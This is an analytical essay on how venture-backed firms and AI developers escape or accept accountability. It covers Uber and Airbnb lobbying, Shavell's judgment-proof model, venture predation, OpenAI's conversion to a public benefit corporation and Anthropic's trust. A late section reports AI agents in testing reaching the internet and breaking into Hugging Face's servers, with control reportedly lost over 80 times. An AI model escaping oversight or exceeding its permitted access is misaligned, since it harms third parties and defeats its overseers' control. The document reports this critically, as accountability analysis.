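Uber got its users to complain to the government. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop operating, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone, and Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later. In New York in 2015, Uber opposed a proposal by Mayor Bill de Blasio by adding a "de Blasio" button to its app. Anyone who pressed it saw a 25-minute wait for a car and a link to a petition. City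 Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and Uber won, at least temporarily.

Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes for short stays, faced a San Francisco ballot measure in November 2015 that would have tightened the limits on such rentals. It ran an $8.4 million campaign against the measure, in which some 2,000 volunteers knocked on over 285,000 doors. Advertisements opposing the measure featured hosts who needed the money for childcare or elderly parents. Voters rejected it by ten points.

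These two victories have different implications for accountability. In Virginia, an official applying the law had to give way to a company's customers. In San Francisco the voters decided, as they are supposed to in a democracy, but television carried over 120 minutes of advertising against the measure for every minute in favour.

### Whether AI companies can do the same

Barry and Pollman think the strategy suits companies that can add users quickly, reach them directly and appeal to many kinds of people. They think rich users help, citing political scientists who say American laws are most likely to change when high earners want the change. Users with modest incomes help because they are more sympathetic in advertisements. Tesla, whose cheapest car cost $70,000 for a long time, had more trouble finding sympathetic customers to feature in its campaign against laws that forced it to sell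 through dealers.

The type of law also matters. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but some states punish unlicensed money transfer with prison, and payment start-ups have been more careful as a result. State and city rules are easier to challenge than national ones because a company can choose where to start and does not have to win everywhere. Politicians respond to large numbers of angry users more readily than judges do, particularly judges with life tenure. The music-sharing service Napster gained users from the publicity around its lawsuit, but it and the television-streaming company Aereo both lost in federal court over federal copyright law and went bankrupt.

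A company that runs a popular chatbot meets most of the business conditions. It can sign up users quickly, it communicates with them every time they open the product, and they range from schoolchildren to bankers. But its users may be less committed than Uber drivers, who could lose an income if a city banned the service. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails can often switch to another. Businesses that have built products on the company's model have more to lose and would make stronger allies.

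The legal conditions fit AI less well. Most AI products could go on sale without any law being repealed, and AI companies mostly try to shape rules that do not exist yet. That makes their campaign spending look more like the carmakers' lobbying than Uber's. The clearest exception is copyright, where developers built their models on a contested reading of the law. But copyright is federal law and federal courts interpret it, so popularity probably won't help AI companies much there, just as it didn't help Napster much. They could still win on the legal arguments, as the makers of video recorders did in the Supreme Court in 1984.

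Pollman's *Adventure Capital* recounts a failed attempt to use size as leverage. In 2023 Sam Altman threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe because of new EU rules, then backtracked when European lawmakers objected. Uber can put pressure on a city by leaving it while still serving nearby towns, but it is harder to put that kind of pressure on a whole continent.

Military AI differs because the customer is the government, so companies have no ordinary users to mobilise. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, argues that venture capital firms reshape defence through lobbying, legislative tools and mythmaking about future wars. Investors have put nearly $130 billion into defence start-ups since 2021. The people most exposed to a faulty weapon did not buy it and usually cannot vote in the country that did, so its makers do not face even the rough check that Airbnb faced in San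 Francisco.

### Why a firm with few assets takes too little care

Unlike a regulatory entrepreneur, who wants to change the rule, a judgment-proof firm can leave it as it is because the firm's assets are too small to pay in full for the harm it could cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled mathematically how this inability to pay affects the firm's behaviour.

Let x be the amount a firm spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm that an accident would do. Society is best off with the x that minimises

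x + p(x)H,

the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A firm that must pay for any accident it causes but has only A in assets minimises

x + p(x)min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Society wants spending to continue until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The firm stops when its last dollar saves it one dollar of expected payments, and it reaches that point sooner if A is less than H. Shavell shows that a firm with very few assets takes no care at all, and that above a certain level its care increases with its assets.

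Suppose a $5 million precaution would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so society would save $10 million by spending $5 million. A firm worth $200 million can lose no more than that, so its expected payments would fall only from $4 million to $2 million. The firm skips the precaution because it would save less than it spent. It would need more than $500 million in assets for its expected savings to exceed the $5 million cost.

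This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays whether or not it was at fault. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would accept the $5 million precaution as proper care, a firm that takes it saves all of its expected liability payments instead of half.

| Firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
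|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million, so it skips the precaution | $4 million, so it skips the precaution |
| $300 million | $3 million, so it skips the precaution | $6 million, so it takes the precaution |
| $1 trillion | $10 million, so it takes the precaution | $20 million, so it takes the precaution |

Some firms, such as the one worth $300 million, will therefore take proper care under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. But the negligence rule works only if a firm can predict what a court will regard as proper care, which is difficult in an industry with few settled safety practices.

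A judgment-proof firm may also take on work that costs society more than it earns. Suppose the activity in the example would earn $12 million. Even with the precaution, it would cost society $15 million, made up of $5 million in spending and $10 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm counts only its own expected payments of $4 million, so it goes ahead.

Firms also have some control over A. A company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little. It can also borrow against its assets and pay the money out to shareholders. If the company later fails, lenders with a claim on specific property collect first, and the victims share what is left.

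This model explains why limited assets weaken the law's effect on behaviour, but it is not specific to AI or venture capital. Shavell's main example is an electric utility with a nuclear plant, and he also mentions fires in nightclubs and hotels. The model gives no reason to think that the problem is worse at AI companies than at other businesses, such as hotels.

### Why a fund may prefer the riskier plan

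Unlike most hotels, venture-backed start-ups have owners who want risk. Suppose a start-up can follow a cautious plan that is certain to make it worth $120 million, or a fast plan. Of every hundred companies that choose the fast plan, ten become worth $2 billion each, eighty-five fail without hurting anyone, and five fail after each causing $3 billion of harm that they cannot pay for.

The fast plan is worth 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, to investors, so they choose it. The harm, which is 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million, reduces the plan's value to society to only $50 million. Society would therefore be better off with the cautious plan.

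Any owner with limited liability has some reason to think this way. But a family whose entire wealth is in the company might well take the certain $120 million, because the fast plan has a 90% chance of leaving it with nothing. A fund that owns twenty such companies can decide based on the average outcome. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) says that venture capitalists care far more about possible gains than possible losses, because a few big winners produce most of a fund's returns. They therefore push companies to take risks to grow very fast.

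Attitudes to risk also affect whether owners insure. In Shavell's model, an owner who dislikes risk may buy liability insurance, but one who is indifferent to risk never does so voluntarily if the firm's assets are smaller than the harm, because much of the premium would pay for losses that the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. A diversified fund is nearly indifferent to the risk in any single company. If the model is right, the start-ups that take the biggest risks are also among the least likely to insure against them unless a law or a customer requires it.

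The example's result depends heavily on its numbers. If the chance of the $3 billion harm were 2% instead of 5%, society would value the fast plan at $140 million and also prefer it. At 5%, society would prefer the fast plan if each success gave people outside the company more than $700 million in benefits beyond what investors earned. *Adventure Capital* cites memory chips and recombinant insulin as venture-backed inventions that benefited far more people than their investors. The model shows that investors and the public can want different things, but finding out whether they do for a particular technology requires evidence about that technology.

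### Trillion-dollar companies and compulsory insurance

A company worth a trillion dollars can pay for a $1 billion accident, so it takes the $5 million precaution. It would also have to count the fast plan's $3 billion harm as its own cost, so it would value that plan at $50 million, as society does, and choose the cautious one. On this model, the leading AI companies are less worrying now than they were as start-ups, or than the small firms that build products on their AI systems are.

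Much of a company's market value consists of profits that investors expect in the future, so an accident bad enough to frighten customers away would reduce that value just when victims were making their claims. Some of the harms that AI developers warn about would also cost more than a trillion dollars, which would make even the richest company judgment-proof.

A company also pays only when victims win. Suppose people harmed by an AI system could prove their case one time in five. The $5 million precaution would then save a trillion-dollar company only $2 million in expected payments, the same amount it saved the firm with $200 million, so the company would skip it. For the largest developers, the difficulty of proving a claim may therefore matter more than the size of their assets.

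Compulsory insurance can correct the incentives of a smaller firm. If the $200 million firm had to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The firm would spend $5 million on the precaution to save $10 million on the premium. It would also drop the activity that earns $12 million, because the precaution and the premium together would cost $15 million.

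This works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise the premium is the same however careful the firm is, and the firm has no reason to take care. It may then take less care than it would with no insurance, when at least its own $200 million was at stake. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can easily inspect, with the quality of staff training, which it cannot. AI safety work includes both kinds. An insurer could check whether a developer had run a standard test before releasing a model, but would find it much harder to judge whether the researchers had searched thoroughly for dangerous behaviour that no standard test covers.

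Legislators could instead require a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that this may wrongly shut out some firms with little money. In his earlier paper, he describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A firm willing to cover that expected cost should be able to operate, but a $2 million asset requirement would exclude it. In AI, a high minimum would mostly protect companies that are already very large.

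Other remedies include making parent companies or shareholders liable, setting safety standards, and prosecuting the people responsible. Safety standards work even on a firm with no money, though a firm that meets them still does not pay for the harm that remains. The threat of prison can deter managers who would not mind if the company went bankrupt. Shavell considers each measure imperfect and suggests that a combination would work best.

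### Selling before the costs arrive

Wansley and Weinstein's theory of "venture predation" explains how a fund can profit from a company that never makes money. Venture capitalists give a start-up enough cash to sell below cost, rivals that cannot match its prices leave the market, and the early investors then sell their shares to buyers who still expect monopoly profits.

Uber is their main example. It raised about $24 billion from private investors, lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it went public, and made its first profit in 2023. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of the combined taxi and ride-hailing market rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020. American ride-hailing prices rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, according to one news report.

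Predatory pricing is illegal in the United States but almost never punished. Since 1993 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to show that the predator had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses through higher prices later, which Wansley and Weinstein say is nearly impossible to prove. The test also doesn't account for investors who have already profited by selling their shares.

Uber's figures are consistent with predation but do not prove it. The report of the 92% price rise attributed it to a shortage of drivers. Passengers had years of cheap rides, and Uber's competitor Lyft survived. Weinstein told Fortune (2023) that Uber "prevailed through burning cash, not through being better", but many passengers who had struggled to find a taxi would disagree.

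To apply the theory to an AI developer, someone would have to show that the company sold below cost, that this drove rivals out of the market, and that early investors sold their shares before the company recovered its losses. The second point is the hardest to show, because several AI developers have extremely rich backers, and Google is much harder to outspend than a local taxi company.

Early investors can also sell before a court decides whether the business is lawful. Giraudo, Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri (2024), in *Competing Legal Futures*, study companies that bet, before the law is settled, that they will be allowed to own and trade something such as personal data. They call the period of uncertainty the "extended legal present" and argue that companies prolong it by stalling and by opportunistic litigation. If investors ignore the chance that the bet will fail, a "legal bubble"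 forms, in which prices rest on rights that may turn out not to exist.

Giraudo and colleagues think that the trade in personal data in Europe already looks like a cluster of such bubbles, and that AI companies are making the same bet with higher stakes. They partly blame the EU's reliance on industry standards in its AI Act, because it depends too much on the companies' goodwill.

Suppose a company will be worth $10 billion if the courts allow its use of data and $1 billion if they do not, and that it has a 30% chance of losing. The expected value of its shares is $7.3 billion in total, but investors who ignore the legal risk will pay $10 billion. A venture fund that sells to them at that price gains $2.7 billion over the expected value for every $10 billion of shares it sells. If the company then loses the case, the loss falls on its current shareholders, who may be pension savers who bought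 the shares last year.

A high price does not prove there is a bubble, however, because investors may have considered the legal risk and concluded, with Uber in mind, that the law would probably change. Share prices can help distinguish the two explanations. If investors had ignored the risk, a ruling in the company's favour would barely move the price, because they had already valued the company as if the risk did not exist. If they had allowed for it, the price in the example would jump from $7.3 billion to $10 billion. Researchers can start to test this now that SpaceX and Anthropic have listed their shares.

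### The case for challenging old rules

Some rules deserve to be repealed. A law that limits the number of taxis gives each licence owner a large benefit and costs each passenger only a little, so the owners fight for it and the passengers do not bother to oppose them. Barry and Pollman describe how this pattern has spread, with fewer than 5% of Americans working in jobs that required a licence in 1950 and more than 30% by 2016. Some states require years of classes before a person can braid hair for money. A company that stands to profit from repeal has a reason to organise the people who each lose a little. Tesla, for example, made more progress against the car dealers in a few years than the major carmakers had in half a century.

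Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer argue in *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation* that companies such as Uber and Airbnb gave Americans more choice and better prices and service. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) presents the conduct of regulatory entrepreneurs as an overlooked opportunity for democratic feedback. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017) are more neutral in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, and advise regulators not to favour either established firms or newcomers by default.

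Pollman doubts that anyone yet knows enough to justify major reform. She points out in *Adventure Capital* that established companies harm people too, and were involved in the opioid crisis and many environmental disasters. Most start-ups fail, often early, so costly rules imposed at the beginning would burden many companies that were never going to affect anyone. She would first like to see systematic research on who is harmed, starting with employees and customers.

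She also cites scholars who disagree about the largest private companies. In *Taming Unicorns* (2022), Matthew Wansley proposes making their shares easier to trade so that prices become more accurate. In *Unicorniphobia* (2023), Alexander Platt doubts that these companies pose the dangers critics describe, including dangers to investors. Even if Platt is right about investors, the companies' products can still hurt people who never bought shares.

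The available data cannot settle the argument. Barry and Pollman rely on well-known cases, including failures such as a group that spent over $20 million on an Ohio marijuana initiative and lost, but nobody has counted how often the strategy works. Shavell's paper is a mathematical argument with no data. Wansley and Weinstein chose their main cases, Uber, the office-rental company WeWork and the scooter company Bird, because these seemed to fit the theory. A better test would compare how often venture-backed firms and other firms in the same industry injure people, how much insurance they carry and how much of the damage they pay for.

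The defence also depends on whom a rule protects. It is persuasive for taxi licences and car dealerships, where change mainly hurts businesses that had been shielded from competition. It is much weaker for rules that compensate injured people, because a company that escapes those rules leaves its victims to bear their own losses. Copyright protects both large publishers and individual writers, so each side in the dispute over AI training can emphasise whichever group helps its case.

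## Case history: OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice since its founding in 2015. It was purely a charity until 2019, when it created a company whose investors could earn only limited profits. In 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation without those limits. Critics say OpenAI dropped each restriction once investors found it inconvenient. The attorneys general of California and Delaware say they made OpenAI keep its safety mission ahead of its profits.

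### The charity and the capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A charity can earn money and pay salaries but cannot distribute a surplus to its founders. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

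The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. Training large models cost far more, and a charity has no shares to sell. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore created a limited partnership that could take investors' money. The charity's board ran the partnership. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in it, and those with a stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Later investment documents advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

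OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and said it expected lower multiples for later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the charity would receive the other $2 billion.

A cap this high rarely limits returns. In the earlier example of a venture fund, the one great success returned sixty times its stake, so a 100-fold cap would have taken nothing from the fund. OpenAI designed the cap in case AGI produced far larger profits than any company had ever made. It also loosened the cap before removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a 100-fold cap into a 600-fold one within about ten years.

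Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Competition authorities later examined this stake. Microsoft received rights to use OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft had no vote on the charity's board. Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, so the board could still decide not to sell AGI if that would be better for humanity.

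### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need the consent of Microsoft or any other investor. Fried and Reiter, who have compared the structures of AI companies, call a body with this kind of power a mission guardian.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. They also complained that the directors had barely explained their decision. Altman returned, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the new board. The other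 three had focused on AGI safety, according to Fortune (2024).

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings.

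The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or regulator overruled them. But they depended on employees who could leave together, and on a supplier willing to hire all of those employees. The episode shows that a mission guardian can lose even when the law is on its side. The staff might have accepted the decision, however, if the directors had explained their reasons and had a respected successor ready.

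Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

### The plan to end the charity's control

Investors then began to make their funding conditional on restructuring. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion round in March 2025 that could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of the year.

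OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would hold shares in it and fund work in health care, education and science. The charity would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI argued that it needed a conventional structure to raise the enormous sums AI development required.

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, objected that the charity would be giving up control of the company, for which a buyer normally pays a premium. In October 2024 he put that premium at $30 billion or more (The Markup, 2025). A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious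 misconceptions" about its charitable focus and said it was still committed to its founding principles.

OpenAI had changed the plan before it sent that reply. In May 2025, it announced that the charity would keep control of the new corporation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

OpenAI's leaders may also have had their own reasons for the change. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, and the board refused. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the charity to fend off a hostile takeover. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the Not For Private Gain campaign, which includes a former OpenAI employee, cites this report and warns that such powers could mainly protect directors from large shareholders.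 The attorneys general and Musk were both putting pressure on OpenAI at the time, so it is hard to know how much either contributed to the change.

### The October 2025 conversion

The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. This stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These percentages fall as the company issues new shares.

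The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Ran the business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Charity's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
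| AGI reserved for the charity | Yes | No | No |

Whether the charity got a fair price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The new terms are better for the charity if OpenAI does moderately well, but worse if it makes the vast profits that the caps were designed for. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $500 billion, the charity would have about $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones, which give it a 26% stake. If OpenAI became worth $5 trillion, the charity would have about $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones.

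The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. OpenAI calls the additional stake "significant" but has not disclosed its size or the details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures. Not For Private Gain adds that the warrant gives the charity a financial reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public.

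According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft lost its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first. Its wider rights to OpenAI's technology no longer excluded AGI.

### The attorneys general's conditions

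Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the conversion, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing, but they did not formally approve it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's list of commitments largely overlap.

The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. As long as the Foundation keeps these shares, the company needs its written consent to change the mission, sell the business or give anyone else a vote on electing directors. The Foundation can lose the shares only if its board chooses to give them up.

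Other shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation requires a two-thirds vote and bars outside shareholders from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If all shares are voted and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. This protects directors well for now, but will protect them less as the Foundation's percentage falls.

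On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, such as lobbying or pricing, they have the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, which is to balance the two.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits. It can also require less drastic precautions, and it reviews how the company develops and releases models. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings. A September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published sets out some of the committee's powers.

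The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require. Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, and must pay for any experts he hires to review the proposal. Bonta cannot veto a change, so he would have to go to court to stop one. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

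The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. At the conversion, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company, and the conditions required only one more such director within a year. Directors who approve a product launch for the company may also have to judge its safety for the Foundation. The conditions require annual training on these conflicting duties. The company's board also decides which of its own members count as independent.

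Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory" because the charity had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooks that the directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023. But given how that ended, a director today might hesitate to do anything similar.

Bonta had mixed interests in the deal. The agreement records the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the concessions he won. Wanting to keep a large employer gives a state some reason to settle. There is no evidence that this weakened the safety conditions, and even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan.

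### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court, alleging that they had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves with assets that donors had given for the public's benefit. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped them. Unlike most critics, Musk had donated tens of millions of dollars to the charity.

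Musk asked for Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had carried no conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The company has also said that Musk favoured a for-profit structure in 2017, as long as he controlled it.

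After a three-week trial in the spring of 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The deadline for bringing a claim generally runs from when the claimant knew or should have known about the wrong. The verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have rejected it, but she adopted it in May and said that substantial evidence supported it. The jury did not decide whether anyone had broken a charitable trust, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows.

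Musk called the outcome a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk knew enough to sue is largely factual. Even if he won, the court would probably order further proceedings on the allegations rather than rule that they were true.

Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict does not show that the restructuring was lawful or that OpenAI's legal form protected it. Deadlines for suing exist so that people do not have to defend old decisions forever, but they also favor a company that changes in stages. In 2019 a donor could still hope that the capped-profit company would serve the mission. By the time the caps and the board's independence seemed in doubt, the period for challenging the early steps might have run out. The attorneys general did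 not depend on Musk's case and obtained their conditions before it went to trial.

### What employees can tell outsiders

Outsiders learn about safety problems at an AI company mostly from the company or its staff. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or mention that they had signed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned.

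Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, believing that he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such a clause and had Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises.

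In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures. The lifelong ban on criticism in the 2024 agreements is strong evidence of an attempt to avoid scrutiny, because it covered far more than trade secrets. However, publicity ended the practice within weeks, without a court order.

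The dispute over three dismissals in the autumn of 2026 is less clear. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

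Three safety researchers say OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a serious security incident. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

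OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of three researchers it dismissed and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or punishing dissent.

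The law probably would not protect the researchers even if their account is right. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on X that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks it probably shouldn't protect them, and a company does need to keep some technical details secret. But an AI company's outside evaluators are usually private groups, so employees can speak to them only as freely as the company allows.

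### The first year under the conditions

The incident that METR investigated happened in July 2026, nine months after the conversion. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

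The incident showed that the safety committee's best-known power, stopping a release, is no help when a model escapes during testing. The committee could have used its authority over development practices to demand better monitoring before tests began. According to the same letter, OpenAI later paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The committee can require such precautions, but a company facing a public scandal may also pause on its own initiative.

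In November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put speed ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so he could have brought much the same case against a company that had never been a charity.

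Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet decided whether this is true. The 2025 agreement was supposed to give his office timely information about the company's operations. If the allegation is true, regular meetings did not give him the information he needed about the most serious incident since the conversion.

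OpenAI was preparing to list its shares in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which is based on a Financial Times report. The article says OpenAI divided its catastrophic-risk team among other teams and called this streamlining before the listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its specialists report to the head of safety. A listing would bring more disclosure and make it easier for shareholders to sue over the company's public benefit, but would add many shareholders whose main interest is the share price.

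### Shedding limits or keeping them

Much of this history fits the view that OpenAI dropped each limit when that limit began to constrain investors. It dropped the ban on paying investors in 2019, when the charity needed capital. In 2023, the board used its strongest power and fired the chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted to do so lost their seats. In 2025, after investors had made their money conditional on a restructuring, OpenAI dropped the profit caps and the rule that reserved AGI for the charity.

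But investors did not get everything in the December 2024 plan, under which they would have owned a company that the charity could not control and the attorneys general could hardly supervise. Instead, the Foundation appoints the directors, and a committee can stop a product launch without considering the cost to shareholders. OpenAI made these concessions to officials whose legal authority came from its origin as a charity. That counts against Veitch's strong thesis that no law can hold AI power to account, at least as it applies to the company that builds the AI.

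Both views are partly right because they concern different limits. OpenAI removed most of the limits on how much investors could earn, while officials preserved several limits on who makes safety decisions. The preserved powers exist formally, but their value depends on directors who mostly serve on both boards and on attorneys general with many other duties. If the committee stopped a profitable release, or Bonta went to court to enforce the agreement, that would be better evidence that these powers work.

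Whether OpenAI evaded accountability also depends on what it is compared with. It is less accountable to the public than it was as a charity, but more than it would have been under its original plan. It also answers to more people than an ordinary company, because an attorney general supervises the body that appoints its directors. Veitch's modest thesis requires harm for which nobody is answerable, and the conversion has not produced a clear example.

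OpenAI's history shows that investors, employees and a large supplier can defeat a board with full legal authority, and that two state officials can make one of the world's most valuable start-ups change its plans. One case cannot show how often either happens, and OpenAI is unusual because few AI companies began as charities.

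## Founding documents: Anthropic's trust and shares, and rival structures

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, set up a for-profit company, so they never had to convert a charity. They later added a guardian of its mission to the share structure. The fullest account of that structure is the prospectus for the company's stock market listing in November 2026. A prospectus describes a company and its shares to potential buyers, who can sue if it misleads them, so it is good evidence of who holds which votes. It is weak evidence of how the holders will use those votes.

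### The Trust in 2023

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a Delaware purpose trust with five voting trustees, is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the original design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that the companies building it did not yet face the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies. They also believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially, so they wanted to bind the company to its mission while still making profits for investors.

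The Trust has the same purpose as the company, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. Trustees can request any information they reasonably need, but Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

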